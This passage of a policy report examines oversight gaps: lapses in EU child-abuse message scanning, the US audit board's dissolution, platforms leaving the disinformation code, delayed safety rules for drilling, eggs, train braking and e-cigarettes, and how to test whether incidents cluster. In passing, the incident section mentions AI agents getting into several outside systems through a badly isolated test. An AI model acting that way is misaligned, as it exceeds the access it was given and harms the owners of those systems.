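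The figures measure detection, so they cannot show whether abuse rose. Reports would have collapsed even if Facebook's users had shared as many illegal images in January 2021 as in November 2020. Abuse may have risen if offenders noticed that nobody was checking, as NCMEC feared, but its reports could not have recorded the increase. It is more certain that investigations suffered, because police had fewer leads to help them find victims and suspects, though nobody has established how many cases they missed.

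An interim regulation closed the legal gap on 2 August 2021, after 32 weeks. It conditionally exempted voluntary scanning from parts of the ePrivacy Directive while the EU negotiated a permanent law. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* notes that EU-related reports still stayed low for the rest of 2021. The regulation allowed companies to scan but did not require it, so each company had to decide whether to resume.

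The interim regulation was also hard to evaluate. Companies that used it had to report on their scanning, but their reports varied substantially in content, according to a text published by EU Monitor. LinkedIn, for instance, counted 8 million images and videos from the EU between mid-July and the end of 2021. The reports had no common format, so the European Commission struggled to add up such figures or tell how much difference the exemption had made.

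### The second lapse

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law, which the EU is still negotiating. Lawmakers extended the interim regulation once, to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission asked for two more years. The European Parliament preferred a narrower exemption that would end in August 2027. After talks with national governments failed, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*). The exemption expired, and for the second time companies had no clear legal basis for scanning.

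This time Facebook's owner, Meta, carried on. In *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (Microsoft, 2026), Meta, Google, Microsoft and Snap called the lapse an "irresponsible failure" and promised to continue their voluntary action. Reports to German police did not fall drastically, although the police had predicted they would. The police had received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, or about 562 a day, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025), an official summary of sexual offences against minors. Nearly three months into the lapse, they were still receiving more than 500 a day, according to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026).

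osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse* reported that Holger Münch, the head of Germany's federal police, spoke of a noticeable decrease in reports. His agency later told Meister that the number of reports often fluctuates and that it could not establish a concrete link with the lapse. These statements are compatible, since the number did fall slightly. The figures cover only Germany, but they make a repeat of 2021 unlikely there.

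The law had lapsed in much the same way both times, so the difference probably lay in what Meta, the largest company, did. It may have judged the legal risk differently the second time. Meister reports that companies relied instead on the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, or on their own terms of service. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says in its *EU Failure on Child Safety* that EU law did not explicitly prohibit detection during the lapse. But IWF's *‘Irresponsible failure’*, a press report that the charity reproduces, calls the scanning illegal.

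The companies kept scanning messages after the interim regulation expired, so police still received reports. But the regulation had also set conditions that these companies had to meet to protect their users, and those conditions expired with it. This left another gap, because users whose messages a company wrongly flagged no longer had the specific protections that lawmakers had attached to the exemption.

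A new interim regulation closed the second gap on 31 July 2026, after 17 weeks. National governments had adopted it on 23 July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). It excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Parliament had insisted on this exclusion in its amendments, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Companies that scan must delete data they no longer need, offer a way to complain, and report their error rates. The first reports are due six months after the regulation took effect. The regulation expires on 3 April 2028, and the EU will face a third gap if the permanent law is not in force by then.

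### The privacy objection

Critics of scanning argue that, whatever safety was lost when it was interrupted, the change of December 2020 corrected a practice that had never had proper authority. The software examines the messages of everyone who uses a service, almost all of whom are suspected of nothing. Lawmakers acknowledged in the new regulation's preamble that this interferes with the privacy of all users, and that companies cannot justify it merely because they were already scanning before the law covered them. Any such interference needs a basis in law and must be necessary and proportionate.

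EDRi's *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* objects that the exemption let large technology companies scan private messages at will, with very few safeguards. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *DSK appelliert an die Gesetzgebungsorgane der Europäischen Union* (2026), Germany's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to give up the idea of scanning messages without any suspicion under the permanent law.

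Errors make the objection more pressing. Of the reports that German police received in 2024, only 106,353, or about 52%, concerned anything criminal under German law. The rest could include private pictures that teenagers had sent each other. Supporters reply that such figures can mislead. When a Swiss police spokesperson said that just under 10% of reports concerned a crime, NCMEC's analysts reviewed the images sent to Switzerland in 2020 and estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic abuse of children. The IWF adds that nobody sees a message unless the software flags it.

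The objection is strongest against software that guesses whether an unfamiliar image or conversation is abusive, and weaker against hash matching, which looks only for images that someone has already verified. It also affects how to read the 58% fall, because the total does not separate missing reports that would have helped police find an abused child from those that would have exposed an innocent person's private messages to strangers.

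### The board that dissolved itself

The US case began when the Public Oversight Board gave up its role overseeing the auditors of listed companies, which it had held since 1977. Most of its members came from outside the profession. The auditors' trade body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, had created the board after Congress investigated a series of audit failures. Every three years, each firm had another firm inspect its procedures, and the board monitored these "peer reviews".

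The board could not fine an auditor or stop one from working, and the firms it oversaw paid its costs. In 2000 those firms refused to fund special reviews of whether auditors were financially independent of their clients. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a passing peer review.

On 17 January 2002, Harvey Pitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, proposed a new body to discipline auditors. He had discussed it with the large accounting firms but not with the board, whose chair, Charles Bowsher, complained about being left out. The board voted to dissolve three days after the proposal, when its replacement still had no members, legal powers or starting date.

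| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2002 | The board votes to dissolve |
| Spring 2002 | The board stops work and a transition staff takes over |
| 25 June 2002 | The telecoms company WorldCom discloses a $3.8 billion accounting fraud |
| 30 July 2002 | President Bush signs the Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| 16 April 2003 | The new regulator adopts the profession's existing standards as interim standards |
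| 25 April 2003 | The SEC declares the new regulator ready and approves the interim standards |
| 22 October 2003 | American firms must have registered to audit listed companies |

The transition staff, most of whom had worked for the board, went on monitoring peer reviews. This preserved their expertise, but the public figures who had given the board its limited authority were gone. Auditors also remained answerable under older law. The SEC could still discipline them, and in June 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had collapsed.

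The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can inspect audit firms, fine them and bar them from auditing listed companies. Congress gave the SEC 270 days to confirm that the board was ready. The board could not write a full set of auditing standards in that time, so it adopted the profession's own standards as they stood on 16 April 2003. Auditors' technical duties hardly changed that month, but a public regulator could now punish auditors who breached them.

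Copying the old standards prevented a second gap, in which the regulator would have existed with nothing to enforce. The disadvantage was that the interim standards lasted far longer than "interim" suggests. The PCAOB did not adopt a full replacement for the interim standards on firms' quality control until May 2024.

The gap lasted 15 months from the board's vote to the SEC's declaration, or about a year from the day the board stopped work. Several of the largest accounting scandals in American history became public during that time, but the misconduct mostly took place earlier. Xerox's restatement of June 2002 covered 1997 to 2001. Of the $3.8 billion that WorldCom first disclosed, about $3.1 billion belonged to 2001, before the board's vote, and $0.8 billion to the first quarter of 2002, when the board was still at work.

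Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, followed a similar pattern. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, counted 92 in 1997 and 225 in 2001, and expected about 250 in 2002. The steepest growth therefore came while the board was still in place. This is stronger evidence that the voluntary system had been failing than that ending it did harm. The figures don't rule out harm from the gap, however, because a fraud that began in late 2002 might have taken years to surface.

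### Leaving the disinformation code

Twitter left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation when the code's binding replacement already had a date. Technology companies first signed the code in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022. Each company chose its commitments from a long list, which included cutting off advertising income to sites that spread falsehoods, working with fact-checkers and giving researchers access to data. The largest platforms also had to report on their progress every six months.

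Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for digital policy, announced on 26 May 2023 that Twitter had left the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation. The company had been retreating for months. After Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, it dismissed many of its content moderators, and in February 2023 the Commission criticised its first report under the strengthened code for lacking data. "You can run but you can't hide," Breton wrote when he announced the departure. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms would begin on 25 August.

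The gap lasted 13 weeks, and Twitter was never held to account for its conduct during it. From August the company, by then called X, had to assess and reduce the risks its service posed, including risks to public debate, and submit to an annual independent audit. The law partly overlaps with the code but does not require platforms to employ fact-checkers. In December 2025, more than two years after the legal duties began, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it had not given researchers proper access to data or kept an adequate public archive of its advertisements.

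The only effect that clearly followed from Twitter's departure was the end of its reports under the code. The effect on disinformation is less clear. In September 2023, a pilot study for the code's signatories compared platforms in Spain, Poland and Slovakia and found the largest share of false or misleading posts on X. It had no earlier figures, so it could not show whether the share had grown since Twitter left in May. A separate study for the Commission, by the nonprofit Reset, found that engagement with Kremlin-backed accounts on Twitter rose by 36% between January and May 2023. Nearly all of that increase came before Twitter formally left, so the company's earlier decision to relax its restrictions on those accounts is a more likely explanation than its departure from the code.

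Other platforms left parts of the code in early 2025, shortly before it gained legal standing. In February the Commission recognised it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective 1 July 2025. From that date, annual audits would check whether companies kept the commitments they had signed. Signing would remain voluntary, and companies could drop commitments before then. In January Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from all the fact-checking commitments before the code became part of the Act's framework, because it considered them neither appropriate nor effective for its services. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, compared companies' new commitments with those of 2022 and found that the largest platforms had dropped about a third of the measures, with fact-checking among the areas cut most.

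Some withdrawals were predictable once auditors were due to check the promises. Google could point out that it had never fully implemented the fact-checking measures. If that is true, users lost little when it withdrew, but the chance to hold Google to its promise disappeared just before that chance would have become useful.

### How the cases differ

| Case | Who withdrew | Did the replacement have a date? | Length of gap | What moved |
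|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scanning, 2020 | Facebook, after privacy law changed | No | 32 weeks | EU-related reports fell by 58% |
| EU scanning, 2026 | None of the four largest reporters that signed the statement | No | 17 weeks | Reports to German police fell slightly |
| US auditing, 2002 | The oversight board | No | 15 months from the vote | More frauds came to light, mostly from earlier years |
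| Twitter, 2023 | Twitter | Yes, 25 August 2023 | 13 weeks | Twitter's reports under the code stopped |
| EU code, 2025 | Google and other platforms, in part | Yes for the code, none for the dropped measures | Still open for fact-checking | Platforms signed up to fewer measures |

The gap was shortest where the law replacing voluntary oversight already had a start date. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense, since the law in Twitter's case had already passed while the others still had to get through a legislature. A set date limits how long a gap can last, but Twitter still left voluntary oversight, and in 2025 the approaching date gave platforms a reason to leave.

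Lawmakers can prevent companies from dropping voluntary rules before they become binding by deciding for themselves which rules to keep. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, adopted the whole set of existing standards as it stood on a given day, so audit firms had no chance to remove the ones they disliked first. The EU let each platform choose which commitments auditors would check. California's SB 53 is closer to the EU's approach, because each developer writes, and can later weaken, the safety framework it has to follow.

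## What happened when binding rules were late?

Delay very probably led to deaths on American railways. After the original deadline for automatic braking passed, at least eight people died in accidents that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found the system would have prevented. An egg safety rule might have prevented or reduced a large salmonella outbreak in 2010 if it had applied a year earlier. The evidence that delay caused harm is weaker for e-cigarettes and weakest for the most famous case, the Deepwater Horizon disaster, because BP already had the kind of safety system that regulators were proposing to require.

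| Rule | Proposed or enacted | First date for compliance | Date that finally applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety management | Proposed June 2009, after a first attempt in 1991 | None before the disaster | 15 November 2011 |
| Egg safety | Proposed September 2004, published July 2009 | 9 July 2010 for large farms | The same |
| Automatic train braking | Enacted October 2008 | 31 December 2015 | 31 December 2020 at the latest |
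| E-cigarette applications | Published May 2016 | 8 August 2018 | 9 September 2020 |

A delay in making a rule can have caused harm only if the rule could have applied before the harm happened and would have changed what firms did. It is doubtful that the offshore rule meets either condition.

### Offshore drilling

In 1991 the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated drilling in US federal waters, proposed requiring every oil company to run a safety-management programme. Companies would have to look for hazards, write down their procedures, train their workers and investigate their accidents. Some companies asked the agency to wait for a voluntary standard from their trade body, the American Petroleum Institute. The agency dropped its rule, helped to write the standard, known as API 75, and asked companies to adopt it. It then delayed until 2006 a decision on whether to make the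 standard compulsory, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official inquiry into the Macondo disaster, *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016).

Adoption of the voluntary standard seems to have fallen in the meantime. The final rule, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), notes that companies responsible for 98% of offshore production reported having a programme in 1998, but only about 60% by 2006. Part of this fall may be due to fewer companies reporting, since the regulator relied on forms that companies sent in voluntarily. According to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2009), 70 of 130 operators had a programme, including all 13 of the largest, and most of those without one were small.

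On 17 June 2009, the regulator proposed a binding rule covering four of the standard's elements. The regulator had linked these elements to most of the 1,443 offshore incidents it studied from 2001 to 2007. All four are also relevant to what went wrong at Macondo, the BP well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling.

| Element of the proposed rule | Incidents in which it was a cause, 2001–2007 | Failing at Macondo |
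|---|---|---|
| Hazards analysis | 185 | BP's risk assessment for the well left out a blowout |
| Management of change (checking the risks of altering a plan) | 108 | Investigators called it "a missed opportunity" |
| Operating procedures | 481 | Transocean, the drilling contractor, lacked some written procedures |
| Mechanical integrity of equipment | 475 | The blowout preventer, a set of valves meant to seal the well, failed |

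Most of the industry opposed the proposal. At a workshop in September 2009, the Offshore Operators Committee, to which BP belonged, compared it to a hurricane, saying both were disruptive and costly to recover from. BP America (2009) told the regulator that its operating system already included every element of the proposal. BP supported such systems but did not support the "extensive, prescriptive" regulation.

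On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded on the rig. The blowout killed 11 of the 126 workers on board and caused the biggest offshore drilling spill in history. Six months later, the regulator issued its final rule, which went further than the proposal by making all of API 75 compulsory.

The ten months between the proposal and the disaster made no difference, because companies would have had a year to comply once the rule took effect. To bind BP on the day of the blowout, the rule would have had to take effect by 20 April 2009, two months before the regulator proposed it. Only the longer delay, dating from 1991, could have mattered.

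Even a rule from the 1990s might not have saved the rig. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that many of BP's and Transocean's existing policies would have satisfied the later federal requirements, but the companies had not put them into practice at Macondo. So although the proposed rule covered the right subjects, BP could have met much of it on paper without changing what happened on the rig.

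Unlike a company policy, the rule would have legally required companies to audit their programmes at least every three years, and the regulator could have fined them or stopped them from operating. An auditor who compared BP's policies with the work on the rig might have noticed that they differed. But the rule let a company's own staff do the audit. Companies could also decide for themselves what API 75 meant by reducing risks "where unacceptable". The duties fell on BP as the operator, although most of the people on the rig worked for Transocean.

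The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the final rule was an improvement but still inadequate to prevent major accidents. It preferred the approach of countries such as Britain, where a company must show the regulator in writing that it has reduced its risks as far as reasonably practicable. Such a rule would have given officials a reason to ask BP why its assessment left out a blowout.

The delay may have done more harm through ordinary accidents. The incidents from 2001 to 2007 included 41 deaths and 302 injuries, many of them in routine work such as lifting loads with a crane. The regulator said safety programmes could have prevented at least some of its most serious cases. This is plausible, but its counts do not separate companies with a programme from those without one, so they are not evidence of how much difference a programme made.

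Waiting produced a standard that industry had helped write and that the regulator could adopt whole after the disaster. But that benefit was available from the mid-1990s, and the later years of delay added little to it and saved little money. The regulator estimated that its 2009 proposal would cost the entire industry about $12.7 million, including a year of upkeep, though companies thought this estimate was far too low.

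In October 2010 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement also used a separate rule, the one most closely related to the physical failures, to tighten its requirements for blowout preventers and for the steel casing and cement that line a well. The 2009 proposal had covered these only in general terms.

### Salmonella in eggs

The egg rule could have made a much bigger difference, because the farms at the centre of the outbreak had warning signs that no law yet required them to act on. *Salmonella* Enteritidis can infect a hen's ovaries and contaminate an egg before the shell forms, so cleaning the shell does not remove it, and the most effective place to stop it is the farm.

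The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a rule for farms on 22 September 2004 and published the final version on 9 July 2009. Farms with at least 50,000 hens, which produce about 80% of American eggs, had to comply from 9 July 2010. Smaller farms with at least 3,000 hens had two more years. The FDA's *Prevention of Salmonella Enteritidis in Shell Eggs During Production, Storage, and Transportation* (2009) sets out the main steps:

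1. The farm buys young hens that a supplier has monitored for the bacterium, and controls rodents, flies and other carriers.
2. It tests each henhouse when the hens are 40 to 45 weeks old.
3. If the henhouse tests positive, the farm tests a sample of eggs four times, at two-week intervals.
4. If any of those samples is positive, the farm must have the eggs treated to kill the bacteria or keep them out of the food supply.

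The outbreak began two months before large farms had to take any of these measures. Reported illnesses rose in May 2010, peaked in July and returned to normal in November. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could not tell from laboratory tests alone which patients belonged to the outbreak, because the strain was the most common of its kind. CDC (2010) therefore compared the 3,578 illnesses reported from May to November with the 1,639 expected based on the previous five years, and found a difference of 1,939.

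The true number was much higher, since most people with salmonella never get a laboratory test. The FDA's rule cites a CDC estimate of 38 cases for every confirmed one. At that ratio, the outbreak made about 74,000 people ill. This figure is rough because publicity may have led more patients than usual to see a doctor.

Investigators traced the eggs to two companies in Iowa, Wright County Egg and Hillandale Farms, which recalled more than 500 million eggs in August. Quality Egg, part of the Wright County group, had been testing its barns and hens since 2006. The tests came back positive on 47% of testing days, and more often in the months before the recall, according to the Department of Justice's *Quality Egg Company Owner and Top Executive Sentenced*. The Eighth Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court, found that the company had no legal duty before July 2010 to follow up these results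 by testing the eggs. Quality Egg tested its eggs only once, in April 2009, after an outbreak at a restaurant it supplied, and never diverted any from sale before the rule applied.

If the rule had applied to large farms from July 2009, Quality Egg would have had to test its eggs repeatedly for months before the first illnesses. FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg told reporters that earlier rules might have prevented the outbreak. CIDRAP News' *Investigators follow egg farm ties in Salmonella outbreak probe* (2010) quotes her calling the timing an "unfortunate coincidence".

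The main doubt is whether the company would have obeyed an earlier rule. FDA inspectors arrived at Wright County Egg in mid-August, five weeks after the rule began to apply. Their findings included manure piled eight feet high, many live mice, and wild birds flying over the feed bins, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hearing on "The Outbreak of Salmonella in Eggs"* (2010). CIDRAP News' *FDA reports pull back curtain on Salmonella risk at egg farms* reported that a spokeswoman still maintained that the company complied with the new rule. An earlier start date would have helped only if inspectors had also come earlier. In September 2010 the FDA planned to inspect about 600 large producers over 15 months, so on a similar schedule it might not have reached Iowa before the following May.

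Testing could also have missed the problem. Infected hens still lay many clean eggs, and Quality Egg's single test in 2009 was negative. Four rounds of tests would have been more likely to find it than one, and the duty to control rodents applied whatever the results.

Voluntary schemes had not closed this gap. About half of the farm sites in a 1999 government survey belonged to an egg quality programme run by a state or an industry group. The FDA credited these programmes with part of the fall in illness since the mid-1990s, but Iowa, the largest egg-producing state, had no state programme. The FDA judged that progress had slowed or stopped and that only a national rule would restart it.

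The slow drafting of the rule may have done more harm than the final year's wait. Sharfstein (2010), in *Testimony of Joshua M. Sharfstein, M.D*, told Congress that compliance could prevent as many as 79,000 illnesses and 30 deaths a year. If so, each year without the rule allowed about as many illnesses as the outbreak caused, and the FDA took nearly five years to turn its proposal into a final rule. The estimate comes from the agency that wrote the rule and assumes that farms obey it, so the real toll of the delay was probably smaller.

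The delay gave the FDA time to write a somewhat better rule. The final version added a written prevention plan, fuller records and a duty to register, which make a farm easier to inspect. It also dropped some requirements that farmers considered impractical, such as wet-cleaning an infected henhouse. Large farms had a year to prepare before the rule applied. Quality Egg was still punished for what it did in the interval, because prosecutors relied on older law against selling adulterated food.

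### Automatic braking on the railways

The railway case shows the clearest link between a missing safeguard and particular deaths. Positive train control uses radio, satellite positioning and a map of the track to detect when a train is about to pass a stop signal or enter a curve too fast. If the driver does not respond, the system applies the brakes. The NTSB had been recommending such technology for decades when a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, California, in September 2008 and hit a freight train, killing 25 people.

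The next month, Congress passed a law requiring the system by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals. In October 2015, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed railways that met certain conditions to take until the end of 2020.

By 2020 the NTSB had listed more than 150 accidents since 1969 that train control could have prevented. These accidents killed more than 300 people. The table shows six of the fatal accidents that followed the 2008 law.

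| Year | Place | What happened | Deaths | Before or after the original deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Goodwell, Oklahoma | Freight train passes signals and hits another | 3 | Before |
| 2013 | The Bronx, New York | Commuter train takes a 30 mph curve at 82 mph | 4 | Before |
| 2015 | Philadelphia | Passenger train takes a 50 mph curve at 106 mph | 8 | Before |
| 2016 | Panhandle, Texas | Freight train passes a stop signal and hits another | 3 | After |
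| 2017 | DuPont, Washington | Passenger train takes a 30 mph curve at about 80 mph | 3 | After |
| 2018 | Cayce, South Carolina | Passenger train runs through a wrongly set switch into a parked freight train | 2 | After |

The postponement can account for only the last three accidents. Congress had originally given railways until the end of 2015 to get the system running, and the 15 deaths in the first three rows occurred before then.

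The eight later deaths are strong evidence that the missing system mattered, but it is less certain that keeping the deadline would have prevented them. Most railways had warned that they would not be ready, and several had threatened to stop carrying passengers or chemicals rather than break the law. If Congress had kept the deadline, some lines would have closed for a time and others might have run illegally. At the site of the Cayce accident, the railway had switched off its signals to install train control. An earlier deadline would have moved that dangerous work to another year without removing the risk.

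The railways used the extra time to develop technology that worked. In 2008, no system let one company's locomotives respond to another company's equipment across the national network. The railways had to develop one, obtain radio frequencies and put up thousands of antennas, and a federal review of the antenna sites delayed construction for about a year. By the end of December 2020, train control was working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track where it was required.

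Some of the delay was avoidable, though. Metrolink, the commuter railway whose train had crashed at Chatsworth, had the system running on its own lines by mid-2015. Amtrak switched it on along most of the track it owns between Washington and New York by the end of that year, a few months after the Philadelphia derailment.

The best argument from the railways' supporters was cost. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the detailed rules in 2010, it estimated that train control would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits. On this view, Congress had set an expensive requirement in response to one terrible accident, and it was reasonable to allow a few more years to install the system properly. Even if this argument shows that the law was not worth passing, the finding that the system would have stopped these trains still stands.

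Congress also attached conditions to the extra time. Railways had to file progress reports every year. To get more time after 2018, they had to have installed all their equipment, secured their radio frequencies and trained their staff.

### E-cigarettes

The FDA attached no comparable conditions to its postponement for e-cigarettes. A rule that took effect on 8 August 2016 brought e-cigarettes under the agency's control and required makers to show that each product was appropriate for the protection of public health. Products already on sale could stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, which were due by 8 August 2018. The FDA would then have a year to review them.

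In the summer of 2017 the FDA moved the application deadline to 8 August 2022 and let products stay on sale for as long as the review took. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued. In May 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the FDA had no power to suspend the law's requirements in this way, and in July he set a ten-month deadline for applications. The pandemic delayed that deadline to 9 September 2020, still almost two years before the FDA's date.

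Teenage use rose steeply in the meantime. The figures below, from the federal National Youth Tobacco Survey, show the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days.

| Year | High-school students | Position of the authorisation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 13.4% | Proposed |
| 2015 | 16.0% | Proposed |
| 2016 | 11.3% | Published in May |
| 2017 | 11.7% | Applications due in 2018, until the summer postponement |
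| 2018 | 20.8% | Applications due in 2022 |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Applications due in 2022, until the court ruling |
| 2020 | 19.6% | Applications due within months |
| 2021 | 11.3% (pandemic survey, not comparable) | Applications under review |
| 2022 | 14.1% | Applications under review |

Use more than doubled in the two surveys after the delay, but the delay may not have caused the rise. Schools completed both surveys in the first half of the year. The 2018 survey came before applications would have been due under the original timetable, and the 2019 survey came before the original year of review would have ended in August 2019. Even if the FDA had not postponed the deadline, a popular product whose maker applied on time could have stayed on sale throughout the rise.

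Juul is the strongest rival explanation. The device, which looked like a USB stick, went on sale in 2015 with a form of nicotine that was easy to inhale in high doses. It came in sweet flavours and spread through social media. Its sales grew about sevenfold between 2016 and 2017, and the growth began before the FDA announced the delay. Teenage e-cigarette use had also jumped earlier, from 4.5% in 2013 to 13.4% in 2014, when there was no federal authorisation rule to postpone.

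The timing of the later fall does not closely match the deadlines either. The 2020 survey ended in March, six months before applications were due. By then Juul had withdrawn most of its flavours, Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, and an outbreak of severe lung injuries, mostly linked to cannabis vapes, had frightened many users. Each of these could have reduced teenage vaping.

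The delay may still have contributed in ways the dates do not show. A company that must show within a year that its product benefits public health has a reason to avoid attracting teenagers, because their use would count against its application. Moving the deadline to 2022 weakened that reason just as the market was growing fastest. Some makers would also have missed the 2018 deadline and lost the right to sell. But nobody can observe how Juul would have behaved under the original timetable, so the size of this effect is unknown.

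The FDA had wanted time to explain what a good application should contain, and it had wanted to keep e-cigarettes available to adults who were using them to quit smoking. Keeping them available did help those adults, but the agency could have protected that benefit with narrower measures, such as earlier deadlines for the flavours most popular with teenagers. A firm deadline did not fully solve the problem either. The FDA struggled to remove unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, and many remained on sale after the court's timetable ended.

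### How strongly each case supports the claim

The list below ranks cases by the strength of the evidence that delay caused harm, so a lower rank does not mean less harm. E-cigarettes affected millions of teenagers, many more people than the railway accidents did.

| Rank | Case | Could the rule have applied in time? | Would it have prevented the harm? | What delay bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train control | On some lines, though most railways were unready in 2015 | Yes, according to the NTSB | A system that works across the whole network |
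| 2 | Eggs | Yes, with a 2009 start for large farms | Probably in part, if inspectors had enforced it | A clearer rule and a year to prepare |
| 3 | E-cigarettes | Applications could have been due in 2018, but popular products could have stayed until August 2019 | Unclear | Time for guidance, and continued supply for adult smokers |
| 4 | Offshore drilling | Only if the regulator had acted years before 2009 | Probably not at Macondo, perhaps in smaller accidents | An industry standard ready to adopt |

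Train control comes first because the law required a machine that intervenes when a person makes a mistake. Once the machine is running, the company's safety culture doesn't matter much. The egg rule relied partly on the farmer's honesty, but it also specified what had to happen after a bad test result. The offshore rule mainly required companies to have procedures, which BP had. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI include both procedures and checks on the product itself, so the harm from delaying them would depend on how seriously companies take the procedures and how demanding the checks turn out to be.

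The egg rule could arguably rank first, because nothing technical prevented a large farm from testing its eggs in 2009, whereas most railway companies probably could not have met their original deadline. Train control still ranks first because the NTSB examined each crash and could say what the system would have done. The effect of an earlier egg rule depends on whether a company that still kept filthy barns after the rule applied would have complied. All four cases are well known partly because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often a late rule does no harm.

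## Do incidents cluster in the gap?

The available evidence does not show whether harmful incidents cluster in oversight gaps. A researcher would have to compare incident rates across many gaps, including those without incidents. The nearest measurements come from the American chemical industry, where a voluntary programme may have reduced accidents but did not reduce pollution. They cover firms that joined the programme, so we can infer little from them about firms that leave one. Recorded AI incidents are rising, but the incident databases do not measure how much people use AI.

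### A higher rate, not a higher count

Incidents cluster in a gap if they happen at a higher rate per unit of exposure during the gap than both before and after it. The comparison with later years is needed because a rate that rises steadily for ten years will be higher during any gap in the middle than in the years before it, and higher still in the years after.

Suppose an industry has had 24 serious incidents in ten years of normal oversight, or 2.4 a year. At that rate, an 18-month gap would average 1.5 × 2.4 = 3.6 incidents, though the actual number will vary by chance. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* incidents when λ are expected is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!. For λ = 3.6, the probabilities of zero to five incidents add up to 84%, so there is a 16% chance of six or more even if the gap doesn't increase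 the risk.

| Incidents in the gap | Probability if 3.6 are expected | Probability if 7.2 are expected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 48% | 93% |
| 6 or more | 16% | 72% |
| 8 or more | 3% | 43% |
| 10 or more | 0.4% | 19% |

Researchers often treat a result as more than luck if it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. By that standard, eight incidents would be evidence of clustering and six would not.

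The last column shows what happens if exposure doubles during the gap, perhaps because the product is selling well. Eight incidents would then be unremarkable. But the column would look the same if exposure stayed constant and each hour of use became twice as dangerous, so a researcher cannot tell from the count alone whether people used the product more or it became more dangerous. A researcher who waits for eight incidents will also miss a real doubling of the danger 57% of the time, so seeing only five is weak evidence that the gap was safe.

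Even eight incidents are weaker evidence of clustering than the 3% suggests. The count of 24 earlier incidents was also partly due to chance, and allowing for that raises the figure to about 5%. Incidents can also share a cause, as when one badly isolated test lets AI agents into several outside systems, so clusters are more common than the formula assumes.

### Four traps

Laws often follow disasters, so incidents can seem to cluster in the gap before a law even when the gap didn't cause them. Suppose 100 unregulated industries each have a 5% chance of a disaster every year, and regulation wouldn't change that risk. About five will have a disaster this year, and if legislatures regulate those five, a historian who later studies the new laws will find a disaster shortly before each one. The other 95 industries had the same gap but are likely to be overlooked. Selection can also distort incident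 counts. Among ten gaps that don't raise the risk, each with 3.6 expected incidents, there is a 27% chance that at least one will have eight or more, and that gap is likely to become the famous case.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. The Chatsworth crash happened a month before Congress passed the train control law, and counting it in the "before" period would make the years of waiting look safer by comparison.

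**Companies disclose more incidents when they look for them.** Anthropic found its own agent incidents only after OpenAI's announcement prompted a search, so the number of known cases rose without any new harm. A gap can also lower the number of known cases. For example, abuse reports in the EU fell after Facebook stopped scanning messages.

**Harm can surface long after the conduct that caused it.** The AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, often adds cases years late. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 cases the database added from May to July 2026. They include a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 and an earthquake alert system's failure to warn millions of people in February 2023. A researcher who sorted cases by entry date would put both in the summer of 2026. Sorting by event date avoids this mistake but makes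 recent gaps look safer than they were, because some of the harm from those periods is not yet known.

**Companies may withdraw safeguards in response to rising risk.** Suppose a mine reaches a more dangerous seam, and the owner abolishes voluntary inspections because they keep stopping work. Accidents then rise, but some of the increase would have happened even with inspections, because the seam was more dangerous. AI companies likewise loosened their promises as their models became more capable and competition grew, either of which could cause more incidents on its own. Separating the causes would require comparing these companies with developers that had similar models but kept their safeguards.

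### Responsible Care

Responsible Care is the voluntary programme whose effects economists and management scholars have measured most thoroughly. The trade association of American chemical companies created it in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association required its members to take part. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as process safety and pollution prevention.

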